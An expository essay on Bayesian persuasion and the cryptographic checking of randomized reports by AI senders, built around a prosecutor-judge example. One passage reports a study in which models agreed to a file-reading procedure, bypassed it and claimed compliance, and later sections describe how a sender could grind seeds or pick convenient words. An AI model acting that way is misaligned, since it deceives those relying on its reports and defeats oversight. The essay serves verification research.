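# Implementing and checking randomized reports from an AI that claims to be committed to them

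## Background: why a sender would promise to flip a coin

A randomized report is a message that depends partly on chance. Someone who knows a fact follows a rule that sets the odds of each possible message, a random draw picks one, and the person who needs the fact sees only the result. Economists study such rules as part of Bayesian persuasion, the theory of how one party can influence another's decision by choosing what information they receive. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, showed that a partly random rule can serve the persuader better than revealing everything or nothing. The gain depends on trust in the draw, and people who read an AI system's message have little basis for that trust because they never see how the message was chosen.

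The sender learns the state, a fact the receiver wants to know, and sends a message about it. The receiver reads the message and acts. A reporting rule is an announced plan that gives the probability of each message in each state. The receiver starts with a prior, which is a probability for each state before any message arrives, and updates it by Bayes's rule. A message raises her belief in a state to the extent that the reporting rule produces that message more often in that state than in others.

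### The prosecutor and the judge

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example, the sender is a prosecutor and the receiver is a judge. Both start with the belief that the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so she convicts when her belief in guilt is at least 0.5. (At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent and, by assumption, breaks the tie in the prosecutor's favor.) The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction, whether or not the defendant is guilty.

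With no information, the judge acquits everyone. If the prosecutor discloses everything, the judge convicts the 30% of defendants who are guilty. The prosecutor's best rule raises the conviction rate to 60% by sending the message "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones, and "innocent" for the rest.

Take 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 70 innocent. The rule produces "guilty" for all 30 of the guilty and for 3/7 × 70 = 30 of the innocent. Half of the 60 "guilty" messages are true, so the judge's belief in guilt on reading one is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5, which is just enough for her to convict all 60. The other 40 defendants get "innocent". The rule never produces that message for a guilty person, so she is certain they are innocent and acquits them. She knows throughout that 70 of the 100 are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the rule to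 get convictions.

The fraction 3/7 comes from the judge's threshold of 0.5. If q is the chance that an innocent defendant gets "guilty", her belief in guilt after that message is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q), which is at least 0.5 only when q is at most 3/7. A smaller q gives the prosecutor fewer convictions, and a larger one gives him none. At q = 1/2, for example, the judge's belief after "guilty" is only about 0.46, so she acquits everybody. The judge gains nothing from the 3/7 rule, because it leads her to 70 just verdicts in 100, the same number she would reach by ignoring the prosecutor and always acquitting.

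Without the promise, the prosecutor can say whatever he likes once he knows the facts. Economists call this cheap talk: messages that don't bind the sender or directly affect anyone's payoff. If the judge convicted whenever he said "guilty", he would say it about every defendant, the word would carry no information, and her belief after hearing it would still be 0.3. So she ignores him and acquits. Kamenica and Lin (2025), in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, confirm that this is the only equilibrium outcome in the example. They also consider a prosecutor who must keep his promises but may not randomize. He can use only a partitional rule, in which each state always produces the same message, and his best option is full disclosure, which yields 30 convictions. To reach 60, he must be able both to randomize and to commit to doing so. Kamenica and Lin show that this link between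 commitment and randomization holds far beyond this example.

A sender in cheap talk lacks commitment power, the ability to stay bound to a reporting rule after learning the state. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume the sender has this power and discuss where it might come from. In their example, a prosecutor chooses an investigation (whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run), and the law requires him to report its full outcome. Chance enters through the evidence, which he does not control. They also mention senders who cannot avoid learning everything but can bind themselves to a random disclosure rule, such as a school with a coarse grading policy or an agency that scores hospitals. An AI system that has already read the case file is in this second position. No forensic test remains to supply the chance, so the system has to randomize its report itself.

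### The second flip

When the defendant is guilty, the rule leaves nothing to chance, so the prosecutor has no reason to cheat. But in 40 cases out of 100, the defendant is innocent and the coin comes up "innocent". Nobody saw that flip, so the prosecutor could flip again and might get a conviction.

If the prosecutor secretly flips the coin again whenever it comes up "innocent", an innocent defendant avoids the message "guilty" only if both flips come up "innocent". The probability of that is 4/7 × 4/7 = 16/49, so about 47 of the 70 innocent defendants get "guilty" instead of 30. A judge who trusts the announced rule convicts 77 people. A judge who knows about the extra flip calculates that a defendant reported as "guilty" is guilty with probability 0.3 / 0.77, or about 0.39, and convicts no one. She also convicts no one if she suspects the extra flip strongly enough, and then even an honest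 prosecutor loses his 60 convictions.

| Per 100 defendants | Convicted | Innocent among them | Just verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk, or no report | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Full disclosure | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Best random rule, followed honestly | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| Same rule with one secret extra flip, judge unaware | 77 | 47 | 53 |

Redrawing, which cryptographers call grinding, means drawing several times and keeping the result the sender likes. A sender who cannot redraw may still try withholding, which means seeing the drawn message and not delivering it. In the courtroom this helps him little, because a judge who knows that a report was due can take silence to mean "innocent". Kamenica and Gentzkow prove more generally that letting the sender conceal results leaves the equilibrium outcomes unchanged, provided that the messages he does send are verifiable and the receiver knows which rule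 he chose. Withholding becomes useful to the sender when his silence could have some other cause.

*Bayesian Persuasion and Cryptography* (Azar, 2026) examines both temptations in a higher-stakes setting, where a regulator publishes the results of bank stress tests. Full disclosure may start a run on a weak bank and full secrecy protects badly managed ones, so a partly random rule can be the best policy. But the regulator sees the bank's books before it publishes, and it may want to replace or suppress an unfavorable draw, even when every result it releases carries a valid certificate. Azar concludes that publishing the method is not enough, because depositors must also believe that it generated the result in front of them.

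### When the sender is an AI system

An AI sender is a language model, or an agent built on one, that examines something a person has not and reports on it. Its operator, usually a company, writes its instructions and may profit from what the person decides. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gives the obvious cases: shopping assistants that earn from purchases, recommenders that earn from engagement, and agents that negotiate for the other side. The paper models these advisers using cheap talk rather than Bayesian persuasion, on the grounds that a language model speaks after seeing its input and cannot bind itself to a policy that outsiders can verify. That seems right for systems as companies now deploy them.

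The experiment had eight models play the sender in a standard cheap-talk game. The model saw a number between 0 and 1 and earned more if the receiver's guess landed somewhat above it. Theory predicts that the sender will be deliberately vague and name only a broad interval. The models mostly stated the true number plus their own bias, an exaggeration that a receiver can subtract. But when a hint in the prompt gave the number of intervals in the strategic solution, the reasoning models named a correct interval in 20 to 99% of their messages, so an operator who wants a strategic sender can probably get one by prompting for it.

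If such a model takes the prosecutor's place, it reads the file, applies the 3/7 rule and sends the judge one word. An operator who dislikes the word can run the model again for a few cents, and the model may have no record of the earlier run. *Information Bargaining* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) divides the usual assumption about commitment into parts: the sender decides on a rule before the game starts, tells the receiver honestly what it is, and then actually samples its messages from it. For an AI sender, it helps to divide what the judge would have to believe slightly differently, into three claims that can fail separately.

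One claim is that the system follows the announced rule. This is false if the judge is told "3/7" but the operator has instructed the system to report "guilty" every time. Another is that the system drew at random. Even with the right rule in its instructions, a model can choose the convenient word without drawing, or keep drawing until it gets that word. The last claim is that the system reported what it drew. This is false if the coin came up "innocent" and the judge read "guilty", or read nothing.

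A sender can announce a reporting rule in one sentence, as the language-model persuader in *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025) does mid-conversation, with no prior commitment behind it. Such a statement may not be reliable. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) told six models to open files one at a time with a reading tool and to take no shortcuts. Under default conditions, the models complied in none of 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure in all ten of its sessions and bypassed it every time. Nine people who read only the models' text failed to recognize any of the 15 sessions in which a model had complied, although the difference was clear from the tool-call logs. This is one author's work on models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may keep such promises better. Readers would still have trouble checking compliance from the text alone, because a model can write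 "I followed the procedure" whether or not it did.

### Seeds, seals and signatures

Providing better evidence than a promise requires some tools from cryptography. Computers usually produce random-looking numbers with a pseudorandom generator, a procedure that expands a short starting value, the seed, into a long sequence of bits. The *DRBG* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, describes the seed as a secret initial value. The same generator started from the same seed always gives the same sequence, so anyone who has the seed can repeat a coin flip made this way and see how it landed. It therefore matters a great deal who knows the seed and when.

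A hash function turns a file or message of any length into a short string of fixed length, or fingerprint. NIST's *Cryptographic hash function* entry requires that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given fingerprint, or two different inputs with the same fingerprint.

A sender can use a hash function to seal a value now and open it later, which cryptographers call a commitment. If the prosecutor published the hash of just "guilty" or "innocent", the judge could hash both words and see which one matched. He therefore attaches a salt, a long random string, and publishes the hash of the two together, which Qagora's *Bit Commitment* page writes as H(m || r), where m is the value and r is the salt. To open the seal, he reveals the value and the salt, and the judge recomputes the hash and compares it with the published one. The salt has to stay secret until then, which can confuse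 readers who know the word from password storage, since NIST's *salt* entry mostly defines it as a non-secret value.

A good cryptographic commitment is hiding, meaning nobody can read the value before the sender opens it, and binding, meaning the sender cannot open it to a different value. These two requirements conflict, as noted in a short Weizmann Institute description, and at least one of them has to rely on a computation being too hard to carry out rather than impossible.

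*Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2023) describes a construction that illustrates the conflict. A seller wants to seal a price, bit by bit. Two public random numbers, g and h, which neither party chose, stand for the bits 0 and 1. For each bit, she raises the matching number to a secret random power, divides by a large prime and publishes the remainder. If the prime were only 7, with g = 2 and h = 4, and she published 2, the bit could be 0, because 2 to the first power is 2, or 1, because 4 squared is 16, which leaves a remainder of 2. The buyer learns nothing about the bit, but the seller is not bound to it either, because she can open the seal as a 0 or a 1. With an enormous prime, the second power still exists, but she cannot find it without solving a problem that cryptographers believe to be infeasible.

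According to NIST's *digital signature* entry, a digital signature shows who produced a message and that nobody has altered it since, and it prevents the signer from denying it later. It does not keep the content secret. A signed "guilty" proves that the word came from the prosecutor's office, but not that the office flipped a coin to choose it.

Economists say a sender has commitment power when he is bound to a rule, whereas a cryptographic commitment binds him to a value. Canetti and colleagues warn against confusing the two, although their own protocol uses the cryptographic kind to achieve the economic kind. The prosecutor who seals a seed cannot swap it later, but he can ignore it or refuse to open it and still write "guilty". The seal gives him commitment power only if someone can check his message against the seed, the rule and the case file, and if he loses the conviction when the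 check fails or he refuses it.

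## When the best report must be random, and when a fixed rule will do

Kamenica, Kim and Zapechelnyuk (2021) wrote in *Bayesian persuasion and information design* that a promise to randomize is "difficult to verify and enforce", because an inspector may be unable to tell a random message from one that the sender picked from the permitted ones. For example, when the defendant is innocent, the prosecutor's rule permits both words, so neither word proves that he cheated.

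The complaint is one sentence with no model behind it, but others have used it. Malamud and Schrimpf (2022), in *Persuasion by Dimension Reduction*, quote it as a reason to prefer rules without randomness. Walsh (2023), in *Mechanisms that play a game, not toss a coin*, raises the same worry about randomized procedures in voting and other fields, and proposes replacing the random draw with a game in which each participant's best move is to play at random.

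If a fixed rule served the sender just as well as a random one, nobody would have to check a random draw. Whether a fixed rule does as well depends largely on how many states the sender can tell apart.

### With few states, commitment power and randomness go together

Kamenica and Lin study settings with finitely many states and actions. Their main theorem is that, generically, commitment raises the sender's payoff if and only if a committed sender does better with a random rule than with any partitional one. "Generically" excludes exact ties and similar coincidences, which would have probability zero if someone picked the payoffs at random.

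To see why, suppose a partitional rule is best for the sender. The receiver then learns from each message only which group of states contains the true one. There are finitely many possible groups, so she can end up with only finitely many beliefs. Barring a coincidence, she strictly prefers one action at each of these beliefs, so a small change in her belief won't change what she does.

Under an optimal partitional rule, the sender in every state already prefers to send the message the rule assigns. Suppose instead that in some state he preferred the action that follows a different message. He could then send that other message in that state with a tiny probability. The receiver's beliefs would shift slightly but her actions would stay the same, so he would do better, and the original rule would not have been optimal. Since the sender would follow an optimal partitional rule even without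 being bound to it, the power to commit does not benefit him.

Full disclosure, the prosecutor's best partitional rule, fails this test because he would rather send "guilty" even when the defendant is innocent. If he does so for one innocent defendant in ten, the judge's belief in guilt after reading "guilty" falls from 1 to 30/37 (about 0.81). She still convicts, so he gets 37 convictions per 100 defendants instead of 30. He can keep raising the share of innocent defendants he reports as guilty until it reaches 3/7, where her belief is 0.5 and she is indifferent between convicting and acquitting. Kamenica and Lin prove that, generically, where commitment power has value, every optimal rule leaves the receiver exactly indifferent between at least two actions after some message.

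That makes the best rule fragile, since an indifferent receiver needs only a slight suspicion to change her mind. The prosecutor can leave a margin by aiming for fewer convictions. If he announces that he will say "guilty" for 1/5 of innocent defendants instead of 3/7, an honest draw gives him 44 convictions. A judge who was sure that he secretly flips a second time after every "innocent" would expect "guilty" for 36% of innocent defendants (1 − 0.8²). That is below 3/7, so she would still convict. If she thought he flipped up to three times, she would expect 49% and acquit.

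The other half of the theorem concerns a sender who does just as well without commitment power. Kamenica and Lin first show that the receiver then answers each message with a single action. If she mixed between two actions, both players would have to be indifferent between them at the same belief, and even then the sender could gain by splitting the message into two that move her belief slightly in different directions. Now suppose the sender uses two different messages in the same state. Because he isn't committed, he must like the resulting actions equally, and without exact ties in his payoffs they must be the same action. He can therefore merge the two messages. After he does this for every such state, each state has a single message, so the rule is partitional.

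A second theorem follows from the same reasoning. Generically, if a sender's best cheap-talk equilibrium requires randomness, he would gain from commitment power. The converse is false, because the prosecutor would gain a great deal from commitment power even though cheap talk gets him no convictions whether or not he randomizes.

Suppose an AI system's operator claims that the system is bound to its announced reporting rule, and suppose the operator does better when readers can rely on that claim. With finitely many states and actions, the operator's best rule then includes a random draw, except in coincidental cases, so readers have a draw to check. If the best rule needs no draw, readers don't need to rely on the claim, because the operator has no reason to depart from the rule.

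Commitment power can still be valuable when randomness is banned. Kamenica and Lin warn against reading the theorem otherwise, since the prosecutor's promise is worth 30 convictions to him even without randomness. A ban does make the judge's job easier, because the rule then allows only one word for each defendant, and the wrong word proves a breach once the truth comes out. The theorem also doesn't determine how much commitment power or randomness is worth. In some settings commitment power is worth a lot and randomness almost nothing, and in others the reverse is true.

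The list of actions has to be finite as well. Kamenica and Lin give an example with two equally likely states, 0 and 1. The receiver answers with any number from 0 to 1 and wants to be as close to the state as possible, while the sender wants an answer more than 1/2 above the state. His best rule is full disclosure, which involves no randomness, but he needs commitment to carry it out because in state 0 he would rather have her answer 1. If she can answer only in fixed steps, randomness helps him, since he can sometimes report 1 in state 0, rarely enough that she still rounds up to 1.

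### How often a sender needs either

Kamenica and Lin also measure how often the sender gains nothing from commitment power, as a share of all combinations of payoffs when each player's payoffs can take any value between 0 and 1. If the receiver has |A| actions, this share is at least 1/|A|^|A|, and it converges to that number as the number of states grows. That number is 1/4 for two actions and 1/27, or about 4%, for three.

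The formula comes from a conversation in which the sender asks for his favorite action in each state and the receiver complies. When she gets a request, she knows only that the state is one of those in which he would make it. The requested action is her best one for a share 1/|A| of the payoffs she might have. She must be willing to grant |A| different requests, so the formula is (1/|A|)^|A|. With many states, commitment power is worthless essentially only when she would grant them all.

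A receiver who complies may still learn nothing. For example, if 70 of the 100 defendants were guilty instead of 30, the judge would convict everyone without any report, and the prosecutor would have no reason to commit to a report or randomize it. The shares also describe a space of possible payoffs, and the interests of a real company and its customers are not random draws from that space. One quarter is therefore a poor guess at how often an actual adviser can do without commitment power.

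In *Truth Revelation, Information Hiding, or Misinformation*, Kazıklı, Gezici and Yüksel (2026) study a receiver who tries to guess the state. They work out when a random rule beats the best fixed one, which can happen whether the fixed rule reveals everything, something or nothing. They also prove that a sender whose expected payoff changes continuously with the receiver's belief should reveal everything or nothing. This result doesn't apply to the prosecutor, whose payoff jumps from 0 to 1 when the judge's belief reaches 0.5. In *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025), the receiver chooses between safe and risky actions, and the optimal outcome must be mixed for a wide range of priors.

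Kazıklı and colleagues call random rules "misinformation", in contrast to partitional rules, which hide information truthfully. The word suits the secret second flip much better than the prosecutor's honest draw, where the judge knows the rule and interprets the message correctly.

### Irrelevant details as a coin

A sender can get the effect of randomizing by basing its report on irrelevant details. In an example from Kamenica and Lin, a school grades its students, and each employer sees only the grade of its own applicant. An attribute of a student is relevant if the employer cares about it or if it affects how much the school gains from placing her, and irrelevant otherwise. A grading scheme is fair if students with the same relevant attributes always get the same grade. The theorem then implies that, generically, a school gains from binding itself to a grading policy if and only if its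 ideal scheme is unfair.

Suppose that 30 of 100 students are strong and 70 are weak, that employers hire anyone who is at least as likely to be strong as weak, and that the school wants everyone hired. This is the prosecutor's problem again. The school could give an A to every strong student and to every weak student born on a Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday. If births fall evenly over the week, 3/7 of the weak students get an A, and 60 students get jobs. This rule uses no randomness, but an employer who doesn't know which day of the week an applicant was born learns exactly as much from the A as if the school had picked those weak students at random.

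Real schools bind themselves more loosely. The University of Chicago's law school fixes the share of students in each narrow range of grades, and its business school caps the average grade in a course at B+. Kamenica and Lin infer that a school with such a policy would ideally like to grade unfairly, although it might not do so under its looser policy. They treat the school and its professors as a single sender, but acknowledge that a school might also cap grades to restrain professors who give high grades to avoid complaints.

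If the state includes birthdays and similar details, there can be very many states. Economists call a distribution of states atomless if no single state has a positive probability, as when the state can be any point on a line. With an atomless distribution and finitely many actions, some partitional rule is always among the sender's best. Kamenica and Lin note this limit to their theorem and add that commitment power can still be valuable. The school would still like to give an A to weak students born on a Friday, so it needs commitment to keep to its rule.

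The mathematics goes back to a theorem that Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz published in 1951. If there is a continuous range of innocent cases and each gets "guilty" with probability 3/7, the theorem guarantees that they can be divided into cases that always get "guilty" and cases that never do, while preserving the overall frequency of each message and any finite list of averages. If that list includes the receiver's expected payoff from each action after each message, she has no reason to act differently.

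Zeng (2023), in *Derandomization of persuasion mechanisms*, extends the idea to several receivers who have private information and report it to the sender first. Under certain conditions, including finitely many actions and messages, every random rule has a fixed counterpart with the same equilibria. Zeng offers this as one reason why letter grades, bond ratings and bank stress tests usually work without randomizing. Malamud and Schrimpf prove that a fixed optimal rule also exists for a continuous range of actions if the payoffs are smooth enough and the distribution of states has a density. This confirms a conjecture that Rayo and Segal made in 2010.

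Such fixed rules can look strange. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025) discusses an example by Gentzkow and Kamenica in which the state is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The receiver takes the top action if she expects the state to be at least 2/3 on average, the middle one if she expects at least 1/3, and otherwise the bottom one. These actions are worth 3, 1 and 0 to the sender. One of his best rules sends the top message for every state above 21/48 and also for a thin band from 8/48 to 11/48. Adding the band lowers the average to exactly 2/3, so the receiver is again just willing to take the top action. States between 11/48 and 21/48 get the middle message, and their average is exactly 1/3. The sender doesn't need to flip a coin, because a state's exact position in the lower range determines which message he sends.

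Real case files contain many details, though not infinitely many. Titova and Zhang show that when the receiver has two actions, using a fixed rule instead of a random one lowers the sender's payoff by less than the probability of one borderline state. For the prosecutor, the loss depends on how finely a detail divides the innocent defendants. If it divides them into equal groups, he can report whole groups as "guilty" as long as those groups together make up no more than 3/7 of the innocent.

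| Equal groups of innocent defendants | Groups reported as "guilty" | Convictions per 100 defendants |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 30 |
| 3 | 1 | 53.3 |
| 7 | 3 | 60 |
| 10 | 4 | 58 |
| 100 | 42 | 59.4 |

### Putting the birthday rule to the test

Suppose an AI system in the prosecutor's place uses the school's trick. It reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for every innocent one born on a Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday. The judge knows the rule. If she doesn't know the birthdays, she convicts 60 people, as before.

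But a judge can easily find out a defendant's date of birth. For people born from Monday to Wednesday, the system always reports "guilty", so the report carries no information, her belief stays at 0.3 and she acquits. For people born on the other four days, only the guilty get "guilty", so she can convict with certainty. She convicts 4/7 of the 30 guilty defendants, or about 17 people, which is fewer than the prosecutor would get from full disclosure. She also has a good reason to check birth dates, because doing so raises her just verdicts from 70 to about 87. This problem has a formal counterpart in Zeng, where the basic model assumes that receivers' private information is independent of the state, and counterexamples show that a fixed substitute may not exist when the two are correlated.

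A detail also fails if the sender can influence it. An operator who prepares the case file can't change the defendant's birthday, but could easily change the number of characters in the file. Suppose the rule divides that number by seven and reports an innocent defendant as "guilty" if the remainder is 0, 1 or 2. An operator who dislikes the answer can add a few spaces and run the system again. If each edit works like a new random draw, one retry yields 77 convictions from a trusting judge, the same as with the secret second flip. The operator can also calculate how many spaces to add to get the remainder they want.

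A detail that the sender can't influence is still useless if he chooses it after learning the state. If he sees that an innocent defendant was born on a Friday, he could claim that the rule had always referred to the weekday of the arrest or the first hearing. With five unrelated details to choose from, each giving "guilty" with probability 3/7, he could justify "guilty" for 94% of the innocent. So the announced rule has to specify the detail and which message each value leads to, and the detail has to be on record before the sender learns the state.

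A detail that meets all these conditions has an advantage over a private coin flip, because the judge can look it up after the verdict. If she then learns that a defendant was innocent and born on a Friday, she knows that a report of "guilty" broke the rule. With a private coin flip, she couldn't tell whether the same report broke the rule. She does have to learn whether the defendant was guilty, since "guilty" is the right report for a guilty person born on any day.

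Titova and Zhang replace the promise with a ban on false statements. Their sender learns the state first and may then be as vague as he likes. With only two states, the prosecutor can't reach 60 convictions this way. If a true statement about an innocent defendant led to a conviction, he would make it about every innocent defendant, and the judge would stop convicting on it. He gets only the 30 convictions he can win by proving guilt.

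He does better if each case also carries a label that the judge can't see. Titova and Zhang use a number between 0 and 1, but whole numbers work just as well. Someone other than the prosecutor numbers the 100 cases at random, giving 1 to 70 to the innocent and 71 to 100 to the guilty. The prosecutor sees the number and may make any true statement about it. He says that it is above 40 whenever that is true. The judge works out that 30 of the 60 cases above 40 are guilty, so she convicts. If the number is 25, he would like to say the same thing but can't, because it would be false.

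With two actions, this method always gives the sender as much as commitment power would. If the states are already rich enough, he doesn't need the label. With more than two actions, the method works only if the best rule leaves him at least as well off in every state as revealing that state would. Every version requires someone who can catch a false statement, so in the numbered cases someone besides the prosecutor must be able to see the number.

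## A random report as a fixed rule plus a seed

The birthday rule uses an irrelevant detail in place of a coin flip. Any random rule can be made fixed in the same way, by replacing the birthday with a random number u that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For a guilty defendant, the prosecutor writes "guilty" whatever u is. For an innocent one, he writes "guilty" if u is at most 3/7 and "innocent" if it is larger. Over many cases the odds are the same as before, but all of the randomness now comes from u.

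The rule can be written as message = f(state, u), where f is a deterministic function and u is the seed. Anyone who knows f, u and the state can work out the one word the prosecutor should have written. They no longer have to tell a random message from a hand-picked one, the difficulty Kamenica and colleagues raised.

The idea goes back to Green and Stokey's *Two Representations of Information Structures and Their Comparisons* (1978). One representation is a list of messages with a probability for each message in each state. The other adds an extra variable to the description of the world and divides the enlarged set of possibilities into pieces. The decision maker then learns which piece contains the truth. Green and Stokey thought the list was simpler but found the pieces more useful for comparing sources of information.

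Their extra variable may depend on the state. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, make the variable uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of the state. Independence matters for checking a report because someone who knows nothing about the case can then supply the number, even before the crime.

We can build f for any rule with finitely many messages by drawing a strip of length 1 for each state and giving each message a stretch as long as its probability in that state. The seed is a point on the strip, and the sender sends the message whose stretch contains it. *Secret Communication with Plausible Deniability* (Cheng, Kim and Tam, 2026) describes this as painting the strip, with one color per message.

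Different functions from seeds to reports can produce the same probabilities. To report "guilty" for 3/7 of innocent defendants, the prosecutor could do so when the seed u is below 3/7 or when it is at least 4/7. If he announces only the fraction and chooses the function after seeing u, he can justify "guilty" for seeds in either range, which covers 6/7 of innocent defendants. A third function would cover the remaining seeds. He therefore has to announce the function f itself before seeing u.

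On a computer, the seed is a string of bits. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) also mentions this option for the theory. Eight bits give 256 possible seeds, and 3/7 of 256 is about 109.7, which the prosecutor should round down. If 109 seeds lead to "guilty" for an innocent defendant, he gets 59.8 convictions per 100 defendants. With 110, the judge's belief would be just below 0.5 and the prosecutor would get no convictions.

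### Four things to check

*Accountable Algorithms*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, points out that a procedure with no randomness, public code and known inputs is easy to check by running it and comparing the results. Randomness and secret inputs make checking harder. The post gives an example similar in structure to the prosecutor's rule, in which airport staff search everyone on a secret list and a random 5% of other travelers. A traveler should be able to confirm that her search followed the rule without learning whether she was on the list or chosen at random.

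For a random report, a checker has to establish the function f, the seed u, the state, and that the sender made only one draw.

Reproducing a random report requires both the function and the seed. An article on the LSE blog makes this point about computerized lotteries, where an expert can read the code and see that it calls for a random choice, but can't reproduce the choice if it depended on things like the time of day or somebody's mouse movements.

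A checker who has both f and u can still be fooled about the state. If the prosecutor enters an innocent defendant as guilty, f returns "guilty" for every seed and the calculation checks out. Azar leaves this problem to auditors, who would have to vouch for a bank's books before the cryptography is used.

The number of draws is hard to check because no single report contains it. A prosecutor who drew five seeds and kept the third can still show a genuine seed, the right function and a correctly computed message.

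Extra draws can also help the receiver. In a reply to a reader, the Princeton post concedes that a traveler could find out within a few trips whether she is on the list. Suppose the judge can get two independent draws for each defendant. All 30 guilty defendants get "guilty" twice, as do about 13 innocent ones (9/49 of them). If she convicts only these 43, her just verdicts rise from 70 to 87 and the prosecutor gets 17 fewer convictions. A judge using an AI system can get the second draw by submitting the same file again, unless the system reuses the seed for that case.

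### If the receiver sees the seed

A judge who sees u before she rules is in the same position as one who can look up birthdays. A report of "guilty" gives her no information if u is at most 3/7 and proves guilt if u is larger. She again convicts only about 17 people, fewer than the 30 the prosecutor would get from full disclosure.

Choosing a different f doesn't help the prosecutor if the judge knows u. Given u, f produces exactly one message for each state, so it is a partitional rule. Making the seed public therefore amounts to picking a partitional rule at random and telling the judge which one was picked. The prosecutor's average payoff over such rules can't exceed his payoff from the best of them, which is full disclosure.

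The same argument applies to any sender who, by Kamenica and Lin's theorem, needs a random rule to get the full benefit of commitment power. Such a sender loses some of that benefit if the receiver sees the seed before acting.

Leaking part of the seed can be worse for the prosecutor than leaking all of it. Suppose the judge learns only whether u is below 1/2. If it is, innocent defendants get "guilty" with probability 6/7, so her belief that a defendant is guilty after hearing that word is 1/3, and she acquits. If it isn't, only guilty defendants get "guilty", and she convicts them, for a total of 15 convictions. Here painting the strip differently does help. The prosecutor can split the "guilty" stretch for innocent defendants into two pieces of length 3/14, one at the start of each half of the strip. Learning which half contains u then doesn't change the judge's verdicts, and the prosecutor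 again gets 60 convictions.

The painting can also affect how much a fully leaked seed reveals. In an illustration by Gentzkow and Kamenica, the states are L and R, and the message matches the state with probability 0.7. They paint the message l from 0 to 0.7 in state L and from 0 to 0.3 in state R. The seed and message together identify the state only if the seed is between 0.3 and 0.7. Moving the stretch for l in state R to the other end, from 0.7 to 1, leaves the probabilities unchanged, but the seed and message then always identify the state.

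Cheng and colleagues restate a condition under which some painting reveals the state for every seed. Each message's probabilities in the different states must add up to no more than 1. The prosecutor's "guilty" has probability 1 when the defendant is guilty and 3/7 when the defendant is innocent, which add up to more than 1. So however the prosecutor paints the strips, 3/7 of the seeds leave the judge with her original doubt.

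Seeing the seed can cause a problem even after the verdict if she can reopen cases. Of the 60 people she convicts, about 43 have a seed of 3/7 or less. When she learns that a person's seed is in this range, her belief in their guilt drops back to 0.3, and she will want to acquit them. The seed has to stay hidden until she can no longer change her decision.

### If the sender controls the seed

If the prosecutor chooses the seed u, he picks a number below 3/7 for every innocent defendant. Each message is still what f prescribes for its seed, but every message is "guilty", so the judge ignores them and the prosecutor gets no convictions, as in cheap talk.

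The prosecutor can still persuade the judge even with some influence over the seed, as long as the judge knows how much he has. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022) show in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* that a sender's payoff can drop suddenly as the probability that he can influence the report rises. In the courtroom example, suppose the prosecutor chooses the seed in a quarter of cases, and the judge can't tell which. He can announce a rule that gives "guilty" to only 5/21 of innocent defendants, about 24%. The seeds he chooses raise the total to 3/7, so he still gets 60 convictions. This works until he controls 3/7 of the seeds. Beyond that, too many innocent defendants get "guilty" even if the rule never gives it to them, and convictions fall from 60 to zero.

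Redrawing gives him similar control. One extra try raises an innocent defendant's chance of "guilty" from 3/7 to 33/49, and a judge who knows about the extra try will convict nobody. But if she knows that he always gets exactly two tries, he can again make the rule stricter. Giving an innocent defendant a 24.4% chance of "guilty" on each try makes the chance over two tries 3/7, which restores the 60 convictions.

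The receiver doesn't need to know the exact number of tries. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, Arieli and Stewart (2025) describe a sender who repeats an experiment as often as he can and shows only the best result. In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and a buyer wants it only if she is at least 75% sure that it is good. If the seller can run only one test and must report the result honestly, his best choice is a test that passes every good product and a third of the bad ones. If he instead has an even chance of being able to run another test after each one, he can use a test that passes every good product and only a fifth of the bad ones. A pass then leaves the buyer exactly 75% sure, because she allows for the results she doesn't see.

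*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) uses a stricter definition of equilibrium and reaches a less reassuring result. The sender runs one public experiment and may then run others in secret. If the receiver knows the maximum number of extra experiments, the sender can run that many uninformative ones and show her all the results, which proves that he has hidden nothing. If she is unsure enough about the maximum, and showing selected extra results would help him after his best public experiment, he can't get his full commitment payoff.

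The prosecutor would be safe in that model, because the judge sees the first result. If it is "guilty", he already has his conviction, and if it is "innocent", she is certain that the defendant is innocent and no later evidence can change her mind. In the courtroom he has a problem because nobody else sees the first result.

Making the rule stricter works only if the judge knows how likely each number of tries is. She can hardly know this when the operator can rerun a model for a few cents. With enough reruns, the operator will almost always get a seed that leads to "guilty", which is nearly as good as choosing the seed.

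### Why a public lottery is not enough

The sender must not control the seed, and the receiver must not see it until she has acted. The function must also be recorded before the sender knows the seed, or he can choose a function that turns that seed into the report he wants.

Ordinary public lotteries meet only part of this requirement. The blog Educated Guesswork describes a simple one in which the organizer publishes a numbered list of names, a selection algorithm, and a way of computing a seed that everyone can verify, nobody can predict, and no likely cheat can control. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, has chosen committee members this way, computing the seed from numbers such as lottery results and the last digits of stock prices. Everyone may know the seed because nothing in the lottery needs to stay secret.

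If the prosecutor took his seed from the same lottery results, he couldn't choose it, but the judge could look it up, and the prosecutor's convictions would fall to 17. The simplest use of a randomness beacon, a public service that publishes fresh random numbers on a schedule, fails for the same reason.

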